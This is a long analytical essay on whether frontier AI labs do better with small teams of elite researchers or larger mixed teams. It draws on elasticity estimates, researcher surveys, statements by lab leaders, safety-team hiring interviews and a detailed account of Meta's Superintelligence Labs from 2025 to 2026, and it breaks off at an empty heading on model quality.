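Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute, from how labs respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, and labs now use far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes staff and compute strong substitutes. At that value, a lab uses about 28% more compute per employee when wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute.

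But models have grown too, and researchers may learn little about a model a thousand times larger from an experiment that was informative in 2018. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimate a second version, which replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make staff and experiments almost perfect complements.

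These two estimates have very different implications for hiring. The table shows what happens if a lab adds staff but no compute, assuming staff and compute start in balance and have equal weight. The middle row uses an estimate from the paper's appendix. The numbers leave out any parallelisation penalty, so the real gains would be smaller.

| Elasticity | Research effort with twice the staff | With ten times the staff |
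|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.89 | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

If the top row is right, a lab with too few chips can still make progress by hiring, but if the bottom row is right, it should stop hiring until it has more chips.

In the bottom row, hiring one person who writes code ten times as fast helps no more than hiring ten people, because the formula reasonably counts them the same. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, by contrast treats taste as a multiplier on compute efficiency, because someone who picks the right experiment learns more from less compute. A researcher with good taste is therefore like an extra supply of chips, and is most valuable to a lab where more staff would be useless. The same is true of an engineer who catches a bug that would have ruined a large experiment. A shortage of compute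 thus favours quality over numbers, in execution roles as well as in research.

The data are too weak to show which row is right. Whitfill and Wu have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their headcounts include product and operations staff. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, the quantity that the second estimate depends on, and they acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong". The first estimate isn't secure either, because it drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently, which changes the result from strong substitutes to slight complements. They also treat all staff as equally able, so their results bear on talent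 density only through arguments like the one about taste.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. One of them said that some methods work only at large scale, which limits what a lab can learn from small experiments. Training a model on human feedback, for example, may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it improves GPT-3. A lab without the compute to test such a method on a larger model might never discover that it works, however many people it employed.

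### What researchers estimate

The Forethought interviews, held in March 2024, also produced some numbers. The researchers imagined a company with 30 digital copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They then estimated how much various improvements would speed up the experimental part of a project, or the whole project in the case of better allocation:

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Better allocation of people and compute |
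|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% faster | 15% faster | 20% faster |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times as fast | Less than from removing bugs | About the same as from removing bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | Little effect |
| 5 | 5% faster | 10% to 15% faster | 5% faster |

The five researchers disagree widely about how much it matters to design and choose experiments well. One said that designing experiments almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another view was that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose experiments. But one researcher thought that a few experiments are probably worth far more than the rest, in which case choosing well would matter a great deal.

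Only researcher 5 clearly expected more from better design than from removing bugs. This is some evidence that execution is not a minor matter, although "bugs" could include perfectly coded experiments that address a misguided question. The scenario also gives people more time to think, not more ability.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports a survey done for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times, higher than the 4 times Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed.

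The median for research taste alone was 3.25. If the two answers are comparable, all other skills together, including engineering, account for a further factor of about 1.9. The people who gave the higher number evidently thought taste was the largest part of the gap, but far from all of it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also use a multiplier of 2.5 for a real lab, which already employs its best people and so would gain less from this change than a lab where everyone was at the median. Nobody surveyed how much less, so they assumed that a real lab is halfway between the two extremes in multiplicative terms and took the square root of 6.25. They give a range of 1.25 to 5 for this multiplier.

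Both multipliers assume the number of staff stays the same, so neither compares a small elite lab with a large mixed one. We can get a rough comparison by applying the parallelisation penalty, with an exponent between 0.4 and 0.7, to headcount but not to ability. Even if the survey is right, a lab with a tenth of a frontier lab's staff, all as good as that lab's best person, would make between half as much progress and about the same amount. It would also have to find dozens or hundreds of people that good. It would do better if its members worked together well enough to reduce the penalty.

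### How the average hides the people at the top

AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, has since replaced this forecast with a more detailed one, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model separates coding from research taste, which includes skill at setting research directions. By default, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best in a thousand, has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. The model assumes that taste follows a bell curve on a multiplicative scale, so a researcher at the 90th percentile has 1.7 times the median taste and one at the 99th has 2.7 times.

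The developers have answers from 12 people about the shape of this curve, and they warn against relying on them heavily. According to these answers, moving up one standard deviation improves taste by about the same percentage near the top as on the way up from the median. If so, the best researchers are the top of a smooth range rather than a separate class, and a lab that just missed hiring the best person in a thousand could hire someone nearly as good.

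The model then takes the average taste of everyone in the lab. One critic objected that the very best people probably contribute more than their share of an average, because they can set research directions for others. If the top three people in a lab of 1,000 each have 3.7 times the median taste, for example, replacing them with median researchers lowers the lab's average by less than 1%. That estimate would be sensible if each researcher ran separate experiments with an equal share of the compute, but it is hard to believe if those three decide what the other 997 work on. One of the model's developers replied that they had planned to try something other than an average but had run out of time.

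The choice makes a large difference. On the newer model's curve, a real lab has only about 9% more taste than a lab of median researchers. If we apply the older forecast's halfway rule to its figure of 3.25 for taste, a real lab has 80% more. Both projects put the best researcher at three to four times the median, but they differ greatly on how much a few such people contribute to a lab. A survey about individuals can't settle this, because the answer depends on how much of everyone else's work the best people direct.

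### Can we trust the survey answers?

With eight answers, the median is very imprecise. Even if Kokotajlo and Lifland had picked eight lab researchers at random, we would need the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest answer to be about 93% sure of including the true median. They instead asked friends, who may well share their outlook. Forethought likewise found its five interviewees through professional contacts, and says they probably best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

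People's answers to hypothetical questions also depend on how the question is asked. Kokotajlo and Lifland found that in the Forethought interviews, researchers' direct estimates of the overall speed-up averaged about 5, while the same researchers' estimates for individual improvements, multiplied together, averaged 14. They had a similar problem with their own forecast of what an army of superhuman AI researchers could do. Adding up the improvements one by one gave a speed-up of 417, which they thought was too high, while two survey-based methods gave about 25.

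AI Futures Project cites an earlier METR study in which people consistently overestimated how much AI tools were speeding them up. Estimating the speed of an imaginary company must be harder than estimating your own. "Faster" is also ambiguous. In a later survey about AI use, METR (2026) distinguished between speed and value, partly because people may use a fast tool for tasks that weren't worth doing before. Similarly, a researcher who finishes twice as many experiments doesn't necessarily double the lab's progress.

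Respondents also have to know who the best researchers are. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether experienced people recognise good research ideas. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. When two researchers had compared the same pair of proposals, they agreed on the better one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers had discussed their scores with a partner and Baig and colleagues counted only strongly confident judgements. Most safety research has no simple measure of success, while a lab can check whether a change to pre-training worked. But if experts often can't tell which of two proposals is better, they will probably also struggle to tell which of two colleagues has better taste without a long record of results.

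The factor of 6.25 is best read as an informed opinion that the gap is large, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Neither it nor any other estimate of ability here supports the idea that a star is worth a hundred ordinary colleagues at the same lab. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite salary differences as evidence of a large gap, but if the superstar effect explains much of those differences, they add little to the survey.

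### Three imaginary companies

One can also approach the problem by imagining a lab without its best people. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three companies that have the same total amount of compute but very different staff:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
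| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | All at the median of a frontier lab | Mixed, as at a frontier lab that has expanded fast | All at the level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose researchers are AI systems that work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Greenblatt argues that gaining time, staff and ability should help about as much as losing them hurts, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

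The argument is mainly about automation, but NormalCorp is a mixed team. It employs perhaps a fifth of the best 1,000 people in the world, and most of its other staff are typical technology workers. SlowCorp shows what might happen if such a lab lost everyone above the median. But it also loses four-fifths of its staff and nearly all its time, so we can't tell how much of the damage comes from losing the best people.

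A rough calculation suggests that the guesses don't fit together very well. Greenblatt and Lifland's parallelisation exponent for this comparison is 0.7, so five times the staff makes NormalCorp about 3.1 times as productive. The survey-based multiplier for having a normal mix of people instead of only median ones is 2.5. Multiplied together, these make 7.7, so if NormalCorp's total advantage is tenfold, having a year instead of a week adds a factor of only 1.3. Either the advantage is much more than tenfold, which Greenblatt's "at most" allows, or ability matters less than the survey suggests.

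Greenblatt and Lifland list several reasons why gains and losses might not be symmetrical. One is that the best researchers matter more than the median ones. SlowCorp has lost its few excellent researchers, which could be disastrous. AutomatedCorp has gained a huge number of them, but they may add much less because NormalCorp already had some. This is close to the view of mixed-team advocates that a lab badly needs some stars but doesn't need everyone to be one.

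Another objection is that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp. One critic pointed out that nobody would know what to do with so many, because today's methods developed in labs with far fewer. SlowCorp also couldn't finish a normal pre-training run, which takes longer than the week it has. If labs had always been like SlowCorp, training runs would be far more parallel and software would do much more of the routine testing. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less. Part of its disadvantage therefore comes from the sudden change, so we shouldn't expect an equal benefit from a change in the other direction.

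The comparison leaves out a small elite lab, which would face the same difficulty. If NormalCorp kept all 10 million chips but only its 200 or so world-class people, each would have 50,000 chips, 20 times as many as before. But they would first have to run the cluster and tools that 4,000 people used to operate, or build new ones that need far less attention.

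## What people who run labs and hire for them say

People who run real labs talk a great deal about how colleagues get on with one another, which imaginary companies leave out. They speak from experience, but most of them are also recruiting when they speak in public. A chief executive who praises the company's staff pleases them and attracts applicants. We should therefore check whether each argument holds up on its own, and give extra weight to remarks that do little to benefit the speaker.

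### A hundred excellent people or a thousand mixed ones

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for talent density on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024. He compared a company of 100 people, all very able, motivated and committed to its mission, with a company of 1,000 in which 200 people fit that description and the other 800 are random employees of big technology firms. He favours the smaller company, even though the larger one has twice as many excellent people.

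Amodei reasons that people who see only excellent colleagues trust them and find the place inspiring. A company that has stopped hiring selectively needs procedures and guardrails to make up for missing trust, and its leaders have to settle internal political battles. It may also split into groups that each pursue their own aims. He says that trust and a shared purpose "can overcome almost every other disadvantage".

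For Amodei's smaller company to come out ahead, each excellent person at the larger one must get less than half as much done as one at the smaller company, even if the 800 others contribute nothing. If each of the 800 contributes a tenth of what an excellent person does at the small company, the 200 would have to lose more than 90% of their output. A loss that large is conceivable if all 1,000 people had to agree on everything. But the larger company could put its 200 best people in a separate building and have an equally talented team twice the size of its rival's. Amodei's conclusion therefore depends on leaders being unable to keep the two groups apart.

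The comparison also changes ability, commitment and size at once, and most of Amodei's reasons concern commitment and size. A hundred merely competent people who believed in the mission would probably also trust one another and need few procedures. His argument works best as a warning against careless growth, since supporters of mixed teams want a lab to choose infrastructure engineers and data staff who are good at those jobs, not to hire 800 people at random.

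Amodei says Anthropic has kept a high hiring bar for software engineers as well as researchers, and has hired many theoretical physicists because they learn quickly. This is closer to Kremer's model, in which every task needs someone good, than to the idea that a few stars do the important work.

Anthropic was also growing fast at the time. By Amodei's rough figures, it grew from 300 to 800 people in the first seven or eight months of 2024, then to 900 or 950 over the next three, so growth slowed from about 65 people a month to between 33 and 50. He suspected that a company has to be much more careful once it passes an inflection point at around 1,000 staff, but gave no evidence for that number. The argument also suited him, because he could use it to present slower hiring as a strength.

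Other parts of the interview give the elite view less support. Amodei was among the first to take seriously the idea that models keep improving as they get larger. He says he was no better at programming or at thinking of research ideas than hundreds of people he worked with, but he tried making a network bigger and plotted the results. In his view, fewer than ten people moved the field forward by realising that scale mattered. That fits the model in which only the best idea counts, but he attributes the insight to open-mindedness. He calls this quality very hard to test for and thinks experience often reduces it. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also favoured young recruits over experienced ones. A lab that hired only people with outstanding records might miss people with the quality Amodei considers most important.

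He also says that Anthropic's advantages in training usually come from improving its infrastructure so that it can run training for longer, finding better data, filtering it better or combining known methods more skilfully, and rarely from a secret method. He calls this a "boring matter of practice and trade craft". The remark is more credible because someone who only wanted to advertise his researchers' genius would be unlikely to say it.

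### Do excellent people need less managing?

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gives reason to doubt Amodei's premise that able people trust one another. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he describes having to ask researchers to give up projects they cared about, and sometimes to share credit for a breakthrough they knew they could reach alone, because two or three people would get there sooner. He finds this much harder in a research lab than among engineers, who assume they are all building one product. He also says that very talented people have "debilitating weaknesses", which are obvious to everyone but themselves. McGrew values trust too, but he thinks a manager has to earn it by showing real concern for the people involved. If he is right, a lab of elite researchers may need better managers than an ordinary company does.

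Labs use procedures partly to make up for a lack of trust, but also to decide who gets compute. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says that every month or two he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, rank them and assign compute accordingly. OpenAI chose the roughly 500 people in its research organisation with great care, yet they still try to make "backroom deals" for chips. Hiring better people wouldn't solve this and might make it worse, since better researchers have more ideas worth testing. More of OpenAI's compute goes to exploratory research than to training the models it releases, so the ranking matters a lot.

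Three hundred projects among 500 people average fewer than two people each, if nobody works on several. The large training runs must take many more than that, so many of the exploratory projects probably have only one or two people. A researcher at OpenAI can therefore belong to a tiny team within a large organisation. When Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues for small teams of exceptional people, he could mean small project teams or a small organisation.

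Anthropic, too, now looks for more than ability. Boris Cherny, who created its coding agent Claude Code, told a conference that the company likes generalists who understand design, product or data science as well as engineering, and wants people with a "low ego", according to Fortune (2026). If a team of elite researchers works only when its members are also easy to work with, a lab can't build one just by hiring the most able researchers.

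### Which parts of a training team can grow

Nathan Lambert advises letting teams grow only where the work doesn't require joint design. He bases this partly on private conversations with leaders of frontier labs and partly on his own work at Ai2. His advice covers the people who develop models, who are a minority of the staff at the big companies.

Lambert's reasons in Interconnects concern team size more than ability. The people who train a model are the first to learn what it can do, and leaders need to hear it from them. In a big organisation, senior directors may protect their own groups by delaying a release until it includes those groups' results. Leaders may also impose a technical decision that the experiments don't support. Too many people "doing stuff" adds noise, and managers are pressured to include someone's work just so that the person has contributed. All of this could also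 happen in a team made up entirely of stars, and it might even be worse there because everyone would have work good enough to argue for.

Anthropic's early figures fit Lambert's picture of a small core. Nick Joseph described a training team of just over 40 people to 80,000 Hours. The whole company then had between 300 and 800 people, so the team was about 5% to 14% of the staff. The 150 to 200 people who work on Gemini pre-training may still fit Lambert's picture, because that number includes data, infrastructure and evaluation, where he thinks growth is easier.

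The boundary of the core is harder to define. Lambert warns labs not to separate engineers too strictly from training, because they have to build tools for the next generation of models and can't do so without talking to researchers. But he wants a separate group for long-term research, because that work would otherwise lose out to the next release. He also infers from the pace of releases that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini teams have a healthy culture of this kind. Because he infers the culture from the releases, these examples can't show that the culture produces good models. He also doesn't name the lab leaders he spoke to, so readers can't check how well they represent the industry.

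Lambert's account of Tülu 3 is easier to check. The project ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024 and used between 100 and 600 chips throughout. The model's scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Curating data probably took the most working hours. Lambert considers data curation, small experiments and keeping up with new methods ordinary work for solid engineers. He attributes success to good decisions by technical leads and managers and to many small attempts.

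After compute, what this project lacked most was people willing to work patiently through dull data experiments. Lambert says more people could have explored data and training methods faster, but someone would then have had to combine their data without lowering the score on any test. That is presumably much harder at frontier labs, which have far more tests. He also estimates that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. So if a small team of ordinary engineers succeeds with a known recipe, we learn little about what the original discovery required.

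### Engineering skill and engineering staff

OpenAI's leaders have long insisted that engineering matters as much as research. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in 2025 that ideas and engineering are both necessary. His example, according to the conference's written account (AI Engineer, 2025), was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom. Alex Krizhevsky had written very fast code for running neural networks on graphics chips, which some people in his lab undervalued. Ilya Sutskever saw that it could be used on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The experiment could not have happened without this code, which might have gone to a less important use if Sutskever had not recognised the opportunity.

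But Krizhevsky and Sutskever were both exceptional, and very few people worked on the project. AlexNet shows that a lab needs engineering skill, but not that it needs a large engineering staff. Chen comes closer to arguing that it needs a large staff. He says that a lab that ranks research above engineering has "completely already lost the game", because a big model depends on many small gains in the speed and numerical accuracy of its code. Without them, a lab couldn't use as many chips as OpenAI does. Making all these gains is too much work for one brilliant programmer.

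McGrew offers some evidence that ideas alone are seldom the bottleneck. While OpenAI was training o1, its first reasoning model, the team already wanted it to use tools such as web search while reasoning. Implementing this took another six months, and it first appeared in o3. Two people at OpenAI also worked together on getting a model to operate a computer before the group that founded Anthropic left. One went to Anthropic and the other stayed, and both companies released such a system years later, once models had become good enough at handling images. However, McGrew chose these examples himself, and he could not have included ideas that nobody had thought of.

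OpenAI gave researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", to avoid the division he saw at Google Brain, where researchers with PhDs were reluctant to write code for data or implementation. He attributes much of Alec Radford's success to the fact that Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models, looked very closely at data and wrote the code to collect it. On this view, execution is part of good research, and a lab makes its researchers worse if it has engineers do that work for them.

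Labs have trouble finding enough people like Radford. Nick Joseph says in Y Combinator's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future* (2025) that very few people understand the whole system, from how a model learns down to how bytes move between machines. Anthropic's pre-training team began with generalists and took on more specialists as it grew, in areas such as attention and hardware. Specialists make each part more efficient, but big changes may be harder to make when fewer people understand how the parts fit together. A lab may have a mixed team because it can't hire 150 people who can do everything.

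When people divide the work, they still have to understand one another. Brockman says that engineers like to agree on an interface, a fixed way for two parts of a program to communicate, and then change the code behind it freely. Researchers are suspicious of this because a bug may make the model slightly worse without causing an error message. On one early OpenAI project, researchers disputed the engineers' code line by line and progress stalled. Brockman got the project moving by proposing several ideas at a time and letting researchers reject most of them. All these people were presumably very able, so a high density of talent didn't prevent coordination problems.

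Praising engineers can also help a lab recruit them. In 2022, Brockman wrote an essay saying that great engineers could contribute as much as great researchers, and one reader emailed him and got a job at OpenAI. More recently, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that being great at writing code "is not enough" without a great team. His view carries some weight because he is famous for coding alone for hours. Chen also credits a "superstar team" with OpenAI's recovery in pre-training, and says that a lab should know which key people it has to keep and trust its ability to develop others. Neither is really arguing for only a few elite researchers or only mixed teams.

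### Whom AI safety teams want to hire

Executives usually talk about their best people, so hiring managers are a better source on what teams lack. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, funders and leaders of organisations for MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety researchers. The interviewees, who were all promised anonymity, included people on the safety teams of frontier labs. The interviewers divided AI safety researchers into three types. Connectors develop new theories and research directions, iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and amplifiers know enough about research to be useful but are best at managing people and projects.

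| Organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Connectors come closest to the popular image of a star, but few organisations wanted another one. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Connectors are still important. Most small groups were founded by a connector to pursue a particular vision, so a second would add little, as in the model where only the best idea counts. Most organisations would have made an exception for a connector with a strong record.

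Groups began to need amplifiers as they approached 20 people. Several growing groups wanted a manager who also had research taste, but found that people with strong taste and vision tended to be worse at compromise. They mostly chose the better collaborator and left the vision to existing leaders. This agrees with McGrew's experience and suggests that it is sensible to have separate roles for stars and managers. One commenter on the report guessed that a new safety team would need one or two amplifiers for every five to ten iterators.

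By late 2025 the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before quality fell, so organisations hired only people who needed little supervision. This explanation for talent density differs from Amodei's. A group may have only excellent staff because it has no time to train anyone else, and could use many more competent people if it had more supervisors. In Garicano's model, too, the expert's time limits how many staff a group can support.

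In safety work at frontier companies, research and production are distinct jobs, according to the 2025 interviews. Labs therefore haven't abolished the line between research and engineering, and a shared job title evidently doesn't stop people from specialising. Production staff have to reduce harmful outputs, for example, without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies often fill these posts with engineers they already employ, who know the systems.

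MATS trains and places researchers, so it has an interest in finding shortages that training can fix. Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, told Into AI Safety that amplifiers were the easiest opportunity for people trying to build up the field. Both sets of interviews also cover safety research, which has fewer reliable measures of success than pre-training and may depend more on experienced supervisors.

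### Does the median researcher set the standard?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues for selective hiring based on how ideas spread. Ideas spread through a field when researchers repeat them, and people of roughly median ability do most of the repeating. If those people don't understand statistics, papers with bad statistics will flourish, even though the best researchers see what is wrong with them. A small community of unusually competent people can therefore outperform an entire field, because better ideas spread within it. For a lab, this would mean that staff who do their own work well but are poor at judging ideas still do harm by making weak ideas popular.

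Critics replied that median researchers may follow the best ones, especially in engineering, where everyone can see whose machine works. Others thought heads of research groups matter more than the median member, or that many researchers know their methods are poor but use them because their careers depend on it. Wentworth's evidence is also thin. He pointed out that fields whose results often fail to replicate tend to attract students with lower average IQs, but those fields also study noisier things.

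When work in a frontier lab has a clear measure of success, the replies to Wentworth seem stronger than his argument. Researchers can measure whether a change to pre-training saves compute, and at OpenAI Chen and Pachocki decide which projects get chips, regardless of what is popular among their 500 colleagues. Wentworth's concern is more serious where results are ambiguous. The safety researchers whom Baig and colleagues studied could barely agree on which of two proposals was better, so in such work a lab has to rely mostly on its staff's judgement. If a lab follows Lambert's advice to let information flow upwards from the people who train models, the judgement of ordinary team members also matters more.

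### What leaders haven't seen

People who run labs can describe how they organise the work, and their accounts are more credible when rivals agree. For example, Amodei and Joseph at Anthropic and Brockman and Chen at OpenAI all attribute much of their progress to engineering. But none of them knows what their lab would have achieved with different staff. Amodei and Joseph can compare Anthropic with OpenAI, where they worked before, but the two companies differed in much besides their staff. Podcasts also rarely invite people whose labs failed, and some of those labs may have hired just as selectively.

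## Meta's elite lab, 2025 to 2026

Meta has made the most explicit attempt to buy research progress by bringing star researchers together. It did so after its Llama 4 model, released in April 2025, got a lukewarm reception. In a September 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said Llama 4 was in many ways a big improvement on Llama 3, but that a frontier lab should have been aiming higher.

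Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave a more specific diagnosis to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. A lab normally has some people improving its current model while others explore entirely new methods. Meta had put all its future ideas into Llama 3, so when it came to build Llama 4 it had no exploratory work under way, while its rivals did. It fell behind on reasoning and on mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each word. Bosworth says leaders weren't paying enough attention. If so, the failure was one of coordination, and Meta might have fixed it by managing its existing researchers differently, though an executive has good reason not to blame his own staff in public.

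Zuckerberg decided to rebuild the team. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), he called Alexandr Wang, the young founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in April 2025. Two days later, Wang sent him a memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. As Zuckerberg remembers it, the first point was that a lab doesn't need many people and that talent density is what matters. He gave this account in October 2026, just as Meta launched its strongest model, so hindsight may have shaped it. But he had said much the same in 2025, before the new lab had any results.

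### Why Zuckerberg wanted a small team

On an earnings call in July 2025, Zuckerberg described small teams as the "optimal configuration" for frontier research. The Stack reported that he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". In September he put the group's size at 50 to 100 people and compared the work to a group science project. He planned to keep the lab very flat because he thought people who move into management soon lose touch with the technical work. He also planned to set no deadlines, saying that nobody knows how long research will take and that the researchers were already competing as hard as they could.

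Some of these arguments favor a small team regardless of who is in it. Zuckerberg connects size to ability in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, saying that few people can hold the whole project in their heads. He also says that a member who doesn't contribute enough does far more damage in this lab than elsewhere in the company. Kremer's model follows the same logic, but it applies equally to the engineers who run the cluster, whom Zuckerberg didn't count among the 50 to 100.

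He also promised more compute per researcher than any other lab. One way to achieve this is to employ fewer researchers. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 1,000 chips each for 100 people but only 200 each for 500. If experiments are the bottleneck, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, the extra 400 people would add little. I think this is a better argument for a small team than the one about holding everything in one's head, and it doesn't require the members to be vastly better than other researchers.

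Zuckerberg later gave an even smaller number, but for Biohub, the biomedical research charity that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, fund. Sina's *扎克伯格：推动AI进步不需千人规模，十余名尖端人才就够了* (2026), relaying a Business Insider story of 12 June 2026, quotes him as saying that advancing AI doesn't take hundreds or thousands of researchers and that a dozen or two are enough. Biohub doesn't have to train a general-purpose frontier model or run one for billions of users, so his estimate is weak evidence of how many people Meta needs.

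### What Meta bought

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Wang joined Meta to lead the new team, as Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset* describes. On 30 June Zuckerberg moved all of Meta's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research. Shengjia Zhao, a researcher from OpenAI, became chief scientist. The core group that builds the models was called TBD Lab, for "to be determined". It had about 50 members that September, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*.

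Reports of what these people earn vary, and Meta has disputed some. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Bosworth told employees that Altman was being dishonest, because only a few people in leadership roles could get such sums and the money was not simply a signing bonus. In August the Wall Street Journal reported an offer to the researcher Andrew Tulloch that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. A Meta spokesman called this description "inaccurate and ridiculous". *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) nevertheless describes offers worth several hundred million dollars and sometimes more than $1 billion.

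Meta mostly disputed how many people got such offers and on what terms. Neither side has published a contract, and the value of a package paid partly in shares depends on the share price and on how long the person stays. Meta almost certainly offered a few people far more than researchers normally earn, but the exact figures are unreliable.

Even the highest pay figures are small compared with what Meta spends on data centres. If all 50 members of TBD Lab earned $100 million a year, which is surely too high, they would cost $5 billion a year. Meta's capital expenditure was $72.2 billion in 2025, and the company expects it to reach $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Witman. The increase alone is more than eleven times that payroll, although some of it pays for computers that run Facebook, Instagram and advertising. Meta told investors in July 2025 that its spending would grow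 mainly because of infrastructure and secondly because of pay, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"*.

### Departures, job cuts and 7,000 reassigned staff

From the start, the new lab had trouble keeping people. Ethan Knight left the core team after less than a month and went back to OpenAI. Two other AI researchers left Meta at about the same time, although the company said they had never joined TBD Lab. In August 2025 Meta froze hiring in its AI division and split it into TBD Lab and separate teams for products, infrastructure and longer-term research.

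In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI units, including infrastructure, products and its research group, FAIR. It spared TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, which is Brooks's argument about coordination. The following month Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR in 2013, announced that he was leaving to start a company.

LeCun has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and was probably Meta's most eminent scientist, but he doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. Meta evidently wanted people who had recently helped to train frontier language models, rather than the most distinguished researchers of every kind.

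The division into core and periphery also caused friction. The New York Times story *Meta's new A.I. superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*, from December 2025, reported tension between TBD Lab and other parts of Meta. Zuckerberg had placed the lab next to his desk, in an area that required special badge access. That helps a small group work without interruption, but it still needs data, chips and products from people outside it.

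In May 2026 Meta laid off about 8,000 employees across the company. It moved another 7,000 to AI work (Chandler, 2026, *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams*). Together these changes affected nearly a fifth of its workforce (Dunham, 2026, *‘We’ve made mistakes’*). Zuckerberg admitted in an internal memo in June that the company had made mistakes (The News International, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg addresses more Meta layoff concerns after admitting ‘mistakes’*, citing Reuters).

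Meta had also considered shrinking some teams by up to 60% and giving much of their work to AI agents. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs when the agents did less than it had hoped. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, describes low morale and a "mercenary" culture afterwards. Most of the people affected did not work on training models, so the episode is weak evidence about TBD Lab. It does show that Meta used a small elite team for one part of its AI work while moving thousands of ordinary employees into other parts.

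On 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent. The app had more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. The day after the launch, Albergotti (2026) reported Tulloch's departure in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. Tulloch had turned down Meta's first offer but joined TBD Lab in October 2025, and he had put off leaving until Muse was out, according to a person briefed on the matter. Nobody has explained his reasons. His departure needn't mean that the lab had failed if he had finished what he came to do, but Meta will not get six years of work from him.

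Meta was still hiring star researchers that summer. In August it recruited Luke Metz, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). Tulloch had also come from Thinking Machines Lab.

### How good are the models?

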